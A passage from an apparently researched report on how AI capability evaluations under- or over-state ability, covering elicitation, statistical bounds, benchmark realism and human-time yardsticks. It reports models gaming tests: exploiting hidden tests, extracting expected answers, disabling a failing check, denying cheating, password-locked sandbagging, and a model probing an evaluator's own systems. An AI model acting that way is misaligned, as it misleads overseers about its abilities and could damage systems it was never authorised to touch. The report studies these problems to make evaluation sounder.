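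The released model scored zero on one test of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the full biology training, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. But the same model never refused in the hacking tests, so refusals did not lower its scores there. A model's refusal rate on one test is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on another. In Astra's tacit-knowledge test, only answers to the questions it declined would show how much the refusals lowered the score.

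Wallace and colleagues then added training for each kind of task. For biology, they combined specialist questions with practice at using a web browser. Scores rose substantially on several tests, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could look things up. The model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built a training set for that skill.

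For hacking, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept a harder, professional set for the final test. The score on that set rose by less than the margin of error. Other methods, including imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four points. In five larger simulated networks, every version of the model failed completely unless it received hints.

The measured shortfall for hacking was small. The model had been trained extensively for multi-step work before the experiment, and most of its remaining failures were general ones, such as poor time management, which a few hundred hacking puzzles were unlikely to fix. The result concerns one model from 2025 and does not transfer to the much stronger models of 2026.

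"Worst case" in the paper's title describes the experiment's aim, not a proven upper bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more varied training data, better scaffolds or further training on biology texts might have brought out more capability. They also did not retrain the rival open-weight models they compared, so those scores may be further below what an attacker could achieve. The experiment still gives a stronger lower bound than an ordinary test of the released model, and later evaluators can learn from it which methods did little.

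### Deliberate underperformance

A model that withholds effort is harder to measure, because giving it better tools or more tokens may not change its behaviour. The evaluator needs a case where the hidden ability is already known. For example, OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, and its accuracy fell by about 16 points.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created such cases by training models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the abilities without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often fully recovered an ability, and sometimes unlocked others too, including ones behind a different password. Reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no examples of good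 ones, also often worked, though elicitation was less reliable without good demonstrations.

An evaluator can use a model like this to test an elicitation method before relying on it. The share of the hidden ability that the method recovers is

(score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a password-locked model scores 20% without the password, 70% with it and 60% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 80%. METR suggested this kind of check in its 2024 guidelines.

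The calculation measures how well the method works, but it can't show how much ability a new model is hiding, because nobody has the password for a new model or knows whether it has any hidden ability to unlock. High recovery would make a large hidden ability less likely. However, for the most dangerous tasks, the evaluator may not have good demonstrations because no available expert can do the task. The experiment's models had also learned a fixed habit, whereas a model that withheld effort for strategic reasons might also withhold it during reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen successes that the model produces.

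### Old models and missing details in published research

Published studies often test weaker systems than a reader would expect. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to measure how far the best model in each paper was behind the best publicly available model at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months apart.

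The size of that gap depends heavily on the assumed test dates. Most papers do not give these dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that report their dates may also be more careful in other ways, so the true figure for the whole literature could lie between the two estimates.

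A 2026 paper that tests GPT-4o may measure it well, and its score is too low only if a reader takes it as a statement about the best current AI. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a study's use of an older model does not make its results wrong. They did not rerun any of the tests, and their audit covers general academic research, not the dangerous-capability evaluations that developers run on their newest models.

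The findings on missing details matter more here. Among papers with full text available, only 21.2% of those that tested a model capable of extended reasoning reported whether extended reasoning was on, and 5.6% of those that tested a model capable of using tools reported whether it had any. Without these details, a later evaluator can't tell how a stronger set-up differs from the original, or how much of the original score's shortfall it has removed.

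In an illustrative calculation, Gringras and Salahshoor start from a score of 80.8% on a software benchmark, apply nine downgrades, such as a weaker model, no tools and a simpler prompt, and arrive at 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct comparisons on that benchmark, and each of those also changes the model. The other six use estimates. An evaluator who ran the calculation in reverse, to argue that a score of 10% should really be 80%, would be relying mostly on guesses.

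### Setting a shortfall against an inflation

Suppose a model appears to solve 50 of 100 tasks, but an audit finds that 6 of the successes were false. The evidence then supports only 44 successes. The evaluator believes that a larger token budget would have more than made up for the 6 false ones, but has not tested this. "At least 50%" might still be true at the larger budget, but only if it produced at least 6 more real successes.

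Now suppose the evaluator repeats the test with the larger budget. The model is scored as solving 60 tasks, but a new audit finds 7 false successes. The 53 genuine successes support "at least 50%" for this set of tasks at the larger budget. The second audit is necessary because stronger elicitation can also increase cheating.

The new score does not support a claim of "at least 60%", because 7 of the 60 successes are false and any remaining shortfall is again unmeasured. The 60% already includes the gain from the larger budget, so that gain is no longer a reason to think the score is too low. Thorough elicitation therefore removes the margin that made the earlier claim safe.

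This is why the shortfall may shrink as developers test harder. If they already use large budgets, strong scaffolds and versions of the model that do not refuse, less of the shortfall remains to offset a given number of false successes. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models also gain less from spreading a budget over separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

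The gap between measured and actual capability can also grow over time. AISI found that newer models gain more from additional tokens than older ones did, so an evaluator who keeps the same small budget from year to year will underestimate newer models by more. The gap grows when testing improves more slowly than the models' ability to use better conditions. GPT-4 Turbo's large gain from the Naptime scaffold measures under-elicitation only for that model and set-up. An evaluator testing a current model can't use that gain to offset false successes and needs a new comparison.

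## Measuring the errors that make scores too high within the test

An evaluator can't tell whether a gain from better elicitation offsets the false successes without knowing how many there are. False successes matter even to a reader who cares only about the test itself. A model can cheat, find or remember a leaked answer, satisfy the grader with wrong work, or get help that the final claim doesn't mention. The evaluator can also inflate a score by trying several set-ups and reporting the best, even if every success is genuine.

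### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, using METR's usual software tasks and ReAct scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with that scaffold. In one task, Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

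METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the last estimate equals nearly seven working weeks. The interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work.

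The estimates differ so much because the cheating affected long tasks, which do the most to determine where METR's curve crosses 50%. When METR dropped the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of these tasks. When it counted them as successes, the crossing point moved far beyond the longest tasks in the suite, so the 270 hours is an extrapolation. METR has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These make long horizons easier to measure, but METR still has to decide how to count cheating.

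METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement of what Sol could do. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment mostly on evidence from outside the test, namely other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The amount of cheating also depends partly on the evaluator. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect it. OpenAI suggests that Sol's behaviour may come from training that made it more persistent, so that it sometimes kept pursuing a task in ways the evaluators had not intended.

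Cheating invalidates the statistical floor, because some of the successes counted in the percentage are not genuine. It can also produce a false off-scale result. In the last row of the table, Sol appears to exceed METR's scale, but in the first row it is within the range that METR considers reliable.

### When counting cheats as failures gives a floor

METR's standard method counts detected cheats as failures. This is conservative, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there.

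Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 40 honestly, cheats successfully on 20 and fails 40. Its score is 40% if the cheats count as failures and 60% if they count as successes. If the evaluator drops the cheats, the score is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Dropping them assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on those 20 tasks as on the other 80. SecureBio makes the same assumption when it leaves out refusals. The assumption is doubtful here, since a model may cheat mainly on tasks it can't solve.

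If the evaluator has caught all the cheating, 40% cannot be too high for these attempts. If some cheating went unnoticed, it can be. Let *H* be the number of honest successes, *D* the detected cheats, *U* the undetected ones and *n* the number of attempts. Let *x* be the share of all the cheated tasks that the model would have solved honestly. The evaluator counts the undetected cheats as successes, so

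score = (*H* + *U*) / *n*

target quantity = (*H* + *x*(*D* + *U*)) / *n*

The score is no higher than the target quantity if

*U* / (*D* + *U*) ≤ *x*

In other words, the share of cheating the evaluator misses must not exceed the share of cheated tasks the model could have solved honestly. If the evaluator misses 5 of the 20 cheats, the reported score is 45%, which is a lower bound only if the model would have solved at least 5 of those 20 tasks honestly. If the model cheats only on tasks it could not otherwise solve, *x* is zero and the evaluator has to catch every cheat. False alarms, in which a reviewer mistakes an honest success for a cheat, lower the score and make it less likely to overstate what the model can do.

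An evaluator can't determine *x* from the original results, but could estimate it by rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed. Without that estimate, the evaluator should assume that *x* is small and that detection has to be nearly complete. The same condition applies to METR's figure of 11.3 hours. Even with perfect detection, the lower confidence limit would be 5 hours, so "at least 11 hours" would not be a statistical lower bound.

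There is good reason to doubt that detection catches nearly all cheating. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a separate AI model reviewed records of hacking tests and flagged actions that broke the rules or went beyond the task. Every model that AISI tested this way tried to cheat some of the time. OpenAI reports rates of 12% of attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the reviewing model may have missed some cases.

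When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI therefore also reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no model has successfully cheated in the results it reports. This supports calling the scores lower bounds more strongly than automated monitoring alone would, but AISI expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve.

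These rates are for attempts, so an evaluator can't correct Sol's score by subtracting 12 points. Many attempts fail, and AISI's review is designed to keep the successful ones out of the results.

Cheating rates also vary too much between models for one model's rate to be applied to another. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% to 62.8% in its own scenarios. If an evaluator counts cheats as successes, a model that follows the rules can rank below a weaker one that cheats.

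It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. *Background*, a page from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tests. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI found no clear trend with capability in its hacking tests and thinks the details of a model's training matter more. The results may differ partly because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible test.

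Cheating can be evidence of a dangerous ability. AISI misconfigured a hacking task, which made it impossible to solve. The model it was testing ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's own systems. AISI says this could have worked if its infrastructure had been less secure. A pass on that task would have been a false success, but a break-in would have been evidence that the model could attack a real system. An evaluator can report such an event as an existence claim without adding it to the success rate.

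### Searchable and remembered answers

CAISI, a government body that tests AI models, searched its past evaluations for cheating. It defines cheating by its effect on the measurement, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. Hamin and Edelman, who described the results for CAISI in November 2025, distinguish finding a leaked solution from gaming the grader.

| Test | How models got credit | Share of all attempts |
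|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answer online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (attacks on known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

CAISI used AI reviewers to find these cases, and people confirmed each one. The reviewers may have missed others, so Hamin and Edelman present the shares as lower bounds. Subtracting such a share from a score gives an upper bound on the share of genuine successes. If a model scored 60% and at least 5 percentage points of that came from false successes, at most 55% of its attempts were genuine successes.

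Answers leak in several ways. Cybench consists of old competition puzzles, and people often post solutions online after a competition. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle using a solution posted online, one in which o3 did, and none among the other models it checked. Each bug in SWE-bench Verified is already fixed in a newer version of the software, and o3 twice found and used the newer version. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left the solution to one Cybench puzzle in a configuration file that models could open.

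Models can also get answers from their training data, and no single remedy blocks every source. Blocking the internet stops a model from searching, but it may still remember an answer from training or find one in the files. Using tasks newer than the model prevents it from remembering the answers, but someone may have since posted a solution online. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes tests of AI coding agents by the software security company Endor Labs. The first results looked strong, especially for Claude Opus 4.8, but a closer review found that some scores were inflated because agents had found answers in their workspace or recalled patches that the software's maintainers had already published.

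Evaluators can measure how much one route to cheating raises scores by closing it and rerunning the test. The evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up test questions online and then blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. CAISI reports that performance fell by about 15%. A drop like this reflects the inflation from only one site, and may overstate that inflation if the site also had material the models could legitimately use.

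Leaked answers invalidate a statistical lower bound on performance on new tasks, because the tested tasks are no longer a fair sample of them. A model that finds published solutions to half of all old puzzles may solve a much smaller share of puzzles with no published solution. Using a published attack is still a genuine success if the evaluation is meant to measure whether the model can get into the software by any route, as with the flaw that Astra remembered on ExploitBench.

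### Graders that accept wrong work

Most graders check for a sign that the model has done the task, such as a passed software test, because checking the whole task would take too long. A model can sometimes produce the sign without doing the work. On CVE-Bench, the model is supposed to exploit a known flaw to cause a particular effect on a server, and the grader checks for that effect. In some tasks, the server has to stop responding. CAISI found that models could get credit by overwhelming the server with data, and several models used the same few loopholes.

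One model's score can be inflated much more than the average across many models. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that would clearly not work as a real fix. In one case it disabled the check that was reporting the bug. CAISI's 0.2% is the share of attempts by all five models it names, and the other four had no such cases. For o4-mini alone, the share was 1%, which added about one percentage point to its score.

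Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model that CAISI examined tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. A grader that requires an exact, unguessable answer can keep score inflation low even when models often try to cheat.

Other audits have found far more inflation. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks. They looked for exposures, meaning shortcuts around the intended task, then checked how the agent had used them and whether the resulting score was misleading. They found exposures and cheating in 67.0% of the records from the Frontier Science benchmark and 66.7% of the tasks in the AutoLab benchmark. In paired comparisons, they measured score inflation of 0.45 to 1.00. If 1 is a perfect score,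 an inflation of 1.00 means the whole score came from the shortcut.

CAISI's figures suggest that these errors are small enough to ignore on some tests, while Shao and colleagues show that they can account for most or all of a result on others. The difference may be due to the tests, the models or how the auditors searched for errors. Because the errors vary this much, evaluators can't correct for them with a standard deduction, such as taking two points off every score.

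Evaluators can also make the grader stricter. ExploitGym, which OpenAI used to test GPT-5.6, has 869 challenges in which the model must turn a known flaw into a working attack. The model gets credit only if it retrieves a secret generated for that run and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on version 1.0 of CVE-Bench, although CAISI had reported the previous year that the benchmark's developers had released an updated version, partly to close loopholes that models could use to cheat. Before relying on that result, a reader would want to know whether OpenAI had closed the same loopholes itself.

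A faulty grader can undermine even the existence claim, which is usually the easiest to defend. If a model's only recorded success on CVE-Bench came from overwhelming the server, nobody has seen it exploit the vulnerability.

### Hints and human help

A hint does part of the task for the model. If an attack has four stages and the model completes each one 70% of the time, it completes the whole attack without help in 0.7⁴, or 24%, of attempts. If a person supplies the result of one stage, the success rate rises to 34%, and with two, to 49%. For a model that can't do one of the stages, a single hint can raise the score from zero to a high one. In OpenAI's simulated networks, for instance, every version of gpt-oss failed completely without hints.

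The evaluator can measure this error by running the same tasks with and without the help and taking the difference in scores. It is an error only if the score is meant to estimate performance without the help. ExploitGym gives the model a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. SEC-Bench Pro, another test that OpenAI used for GPT-5.6, withholds the original triggering input, the patch and the detailed report, so the model must find the flaw from limited information. A high score on ExploitGym could be a lower bound for an attacker who starts with a detailed bug report, but not for one who has only the software.

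Help during a long run is easier to overlook. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol look for flaws in widely used software over several days, and reports that it produced credible leads, including some that gave it partial control over a program. OpenAI also says the model's campaigns were "supervised and redirected over time". If people did the redirecting, the result is evidence of what the model can do with expert guidance, and an attacker without that guidance might get less from it.

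AISI's result for Sol shows how a claim can include the help the model received. Sol completed a simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts. OpenAI reports that AISI judged it capable of attacking at least small, weakly defended networks once it is already inside and someone has directed it to attack. Without those conditions, the claim would also cover attackers who still have to find a way in, which the result does not support.

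Unreported help in a test invalidates the elicitation floor as well as the real-world floor, because an attacker can't reproduce the tested set-up if it included an expert they don't have.

### Selection of the best result

An evaluator who wants strong elicitation will try several prompts and scaffolds. Reporting the highest score then creates an upward bias.

Imagine ten set-ups, each with a true success rate of 30%. The evaluator runs all ten on 50 tasks, so each set-up should solve 15 on average. By chance, some will solve more and some fewer. If the results are independent, the standard error of each score is

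√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) = 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The best set-up should therefore score about

30% + 1.54 × 6.5% = 40%

although it is no better than the other nine. The bias grows with the number of set-ups and shrinks with the number of tasks.

| Set-ups tried | Expected best score on 50 tasks | Expected best score on 500 tasks |
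|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 34% | 31% |
| 5 | 38% | 32% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 42% | 34% |

In practice the set-ups share a model and a set of tasks, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. This makes the highest score less extreme than in the table.

Selecting the best set-up does not affect the existence claim, because the successes are real, but it makes the statistical floor unreliable. In this example, the 95% lower confidence limit exceeds the true rate of 30% if a set-up solves at least 21 of the 50 tasks. A single set-up has a 4.8% chance of doing so, but the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or 39%, so an evaluator who calculates the limit as if the best set-up were the only one will set the floor too high that often.

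The evaluator can remove this bias by picking the best set-up on the first 50 tasks, then running it on 50 tasks that weren't used to choose it. Its expected score is now 30%, because the luck that made it the winner does not carry over. If one set-up really is better than the rest, its advantage should appear on the new tasks too, so tuning can still raise the score, but only by as much as it improves performance. The ordinary confidence limit is also valid again.

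METR works this way. It chooses a scaffold and fixes technical problems on a small development set, then measures the model on a larger, separate set of tasks. That measurement has to be final. If an evaluator sees a disappointing result on the fresh tasks, tries the second-best set-up and reports the higher score, the score is again biased upward.

Fresh tasks are expensive, especially long ones. An evaluator who has none can instead calculate a stricter lower limit that accounts for the number of set-ups tried. With ten set-ups, the evaluator divides the permitted error of 5% by ten and calculates a 99.5% limit for each. If the best set-up solved 20 of 50 tasks, the usual 95% limit is about 28% and the stricter one is about 23%. The stricter limit is valid even when the set-ups tend to succeed on the same tasks, but it is lower than the limit that a good result on fresh tasks would give.

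The model can also do the selecting. MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI's set of 72 machine-learning problems, lets a model make up to three submissions, see how each performs on the test data and improve its solution. The score includes any gain from fitting those data, so it may overstate how well the model would do for someone building a system without such feedback.

Other published scores combine several attempts, which changes what they measure. In ExploitBench, OpenAI credits a model with every step towards an attack that it achieved in any of five runs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of Irregular's 11 long hacking exercises (64%) at least once, but its average success rate was 28%.

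The way evaluators select tasks can bias comparisons between models. OpenAI built its current set of 63 hacking puzzles from ones that an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so GPT-5.3-Codex would probably do somewhat better if OpenAI reran it on the same puzzles. The selection does not inflate Sol's 96.7% score on the set, but an evaluator who compared that score with the older model's original results would overestimate the improvement.

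## Checking whether the test is easier than the real task

A model can earn its test score without cheating and still do worse on the real task, because the test is easier. This matters if an evaluator claims a lower bound on real-world success, for example that attackers using the model would succeed at least 40% of the time, but not if the evaluator claims only that the model solves 40% of a certain kind of hacking puzzle.

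### How tests become easier

Evaluators like tasks that software can grade, which need clear goals. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train on. Training increasingly resembles benchmarks, so a model may do well on new benchmark tasks without doing equally well on work that takes a different form. An audit for leaked answers would not detect this problem, because the model has never seen the answers to the new tasks.

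A clear goal also helps the model while it works. A blog review of METR's first time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, argues that the most important question about a month-long task is whether it comes with a "test oracle", a way for the model to check whether its work is correct. With an oracle, a model can keep revising until the work passes. The reviewer notes that in most software jobs, it is unclear what counts as correct and nobody is available to check.

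Mistakes usually cost nothing in a test. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medical multiple-choice questions, where a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know, although guessing would make it a worse aid to a doctor. In hacking, a failed attempt can alert the people who defend the network. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of getting the attacker shut out for good. An attacker who keeps trying then breaks in with probability

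*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and nobody is watching, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get in. If each failed attempt has a 20% chance of ending the attack, the attacker's overall chance of getting in is only 21%. A test without defenders that allows enough attempts would give a result near 100% for the same model.

Some tests also leave out part of the job. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed long, realistic trials of AI agents and found that agents remain unreliable when they work by looking at a screen. The tasks they can manage this way are 10 to 100 times shorter than those they can manage through text. A test run entirely on a command line is weak evidence of how an agent would perform in an attack that also requires clicking through a website.

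### Work that software cannot grade

METR tried to include less tidy work in its November 2026 update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on whether public models could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

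On tasks with checkable answers, the models kept improving quickly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The figure has passed through two news outlets, so it is best treated as approximate. Even if it is exact, it is not a lower bound for every kind of week-long work, as the evaluation-design task shows. The zero on that task would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human proposals METR's staff would have found useful, since designing a good evaluation is hard for people too.

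*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a similar warning about trends. It found faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, and software can easily check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the index behind the estimate covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

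If several benchmarks are easier than the real task for the same reason, their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, and averaging them doesn't remove the error. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's time horizons, and a common reply is that other benchmarks show similar trends. In a comment on Transformer's site, the author answers that many of those benchmarks rely on guesses of how long people take, that their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and that AI companies train heavily for all of them.

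### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

Records of ordinary work avoid some of these problems, because nobody designed the tasks to be gradable. AI self-improvement is one of the risks OpenAI tracks, so the work its researchers give to coding agents is close to the real task for that risk. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finished such work without human intervention. The first two rows of this table show these estimates.

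| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two rows are rough estimates, made by drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the logarithmic midpoint of each band (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 80% horizon is especially uncertain because it lies far below the shortest task in either band.

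Success rates varied widely by type of work. Between August and October, OpenAI's estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An average would be a poor lower bound for someone who mainly needs code that runs finished models.

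These figures have errors of their own. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% can't be attributed to capability alone. The rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to hand over only suitable tasks, and it would understate the improvement if they began handing over harder ones. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, which would make the rates too high. But a researcher may step in simply to save time when the agent would have finished alone, which would make the rates too low.

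How an evaluation counts human help can greatly change its reported success rate. In OpenAI's first report of this kind, from September, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour band had needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The success rate for that band was therefore more than double the rate at which agents succeeded alone. The Rundown AI adds that the September charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which made the charts too favourable if those tasks were mostly failures.

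### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the OpenAI data and a similar chart from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He puts the 80% time horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly 9 and 6 hours.

Naam's adjustment narrows this gap. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

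The 9-hour benchmark figure is the weaker side of the comparison because METR did not measure it. Naam estimated it from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five more points double the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using 4 hours instead of 9 makes the gap at OpenAI 15-fold, about twice as large.

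The choice of 80% also widens the gap. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon follows from the 50% horizon *h* and the slope β:

80% horizon = *h* × 4^(−1/β)

METR (2026) warns that the 80% figure is not an independent estimate. The curve has only two parameters, so better results on the hardest tasks can even lower the 80% horizon. For Mythos Preview, horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80% imply a β of 1. OpenAI's October figures imply a β of about 0.66, which gives a flatter curve with the 80% point much further below the 50% point. At 50%, Mythos Preview's 16 hours is only about seven times the 2.2 hours in the table. If Astra's horizon is a 40-hour week, it is about 18 times the table's figure.

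The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* is even more critical of the 80% horizons, calling them "an order of magnitude off". It also shows that four reasonable models fit METR's past data about equally well but give very different forecasts, which is another reason not to treat an extrapolated horizon as a measurement.

The hours also refer to different kinds of workers, since METR times people who are new to the task, while OpenAI's staff know their own projects. Naam acknowledges that METR's human times may be up to ten times longer than an expert's. If the full factor of ten applied, a gap of 7 to 33 times would shrink to at most about threefold, and might disappear. The true factor probably varies by task, and nobody has measured it for OpenAI's tasks.

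Naam also argues that real-world progress is slow, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew little between June and October. The table shows that it has risen only from 13 to 16 minutes since March. But the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months, compared with about every four for METR's benchmark horizon. The agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, although a curve through two points can't firmly establish this.

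Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is not a lower bound on the hours of real work an agent can take over. But his 33-fold gap is not a good estimate of how much the benchmark overstates ability, because much of the gap may come from comparing different people's hours.

### Human time as a yardstick

Errors in measuring how long people take on tasks affect every claim that states an AI model's capability in hours. For its first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise, but expertise varies. The blog review discusses a task that involves speeding up a program with graphics chips. Someone who already knew the program might be faster than METR's expert, and someone who knew nothing about graphics chips would be slower.

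If all the human times are too long by the same factor, the time horizon is too long by that factor, but the success rates and the slope of the curve stay the same. A reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026 put the possible error at a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a horizon of 16 hours, that gives a range of about 7 to 37 hours, before allowing for chance or cheating. If the error is larger for long tasks than for short ones, the slope also changes, and the evaluator has to refit the curve.

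The direction of this error is unknown, so it can't offset a false success or justify calling the horizon a lower bound. An evaluator who wants a lower bound in hours has to use the bottom of the range. The commenter in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* agrees that estimates are quite sensitive to the human times and that METR needs better ones. An evaluator could narrow the range by choosing which people the claim refers to, such as experienced employees, and having several of them do a sample of the longest tasks.

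A plain success rate on a fixed set of tasks doesn't have this problem, because "the model solved 40 of these 100 tasks" stays true whether the tasks take people two hours or five.

### From written answers to laboratory work

In biology, the real task is harder than the test partly because it involves physical lab work. Astra scored well above the comparison line on written questions about virology troubleshooting, but the test didn't require anyone to keep cells alive or notice that a sample was contaminated. A novice working with a chatbot has to do both and also know what to ask.

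Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to do a series of laboratory tasks with or without AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the two groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five.

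With so few completions, the trial can't settle whether AI helps. The standard error of the difference is nearly 4 percentage points, so AI could have raised or lowered the completion rate by several points. For individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around that estimate includes the possibility of no effect. An effect of that size would compound over a longer procedure. If success became 1.4 times as likely on each of three consecutive tasks, completing all three would become about 2.7 times as likely (1.4³).

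The trial also shows why a success rate is the wrong measure for some claims. If an evaluator had tested only the group with AI, they could have accurately reported that novices using it complete the sequence about 5% of the time. But that rate wouldn't show whether the AI had contributed, because the group without AI did as well. A claim that a model gives people meaningful help needs a lower bound on the difference between the groups, and for the core sequence the trial doesn't provide one above zero.

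The trial's result is evidence against assuming that a high score on written questions means success in the lab. A developer who wants to infer one from the other for a new model needs a trial of that model. The result is not evidence that Astra would fail to help a novice, because the models in the trial are more than a year old and current ones are much stronger.

### When the real task is easier

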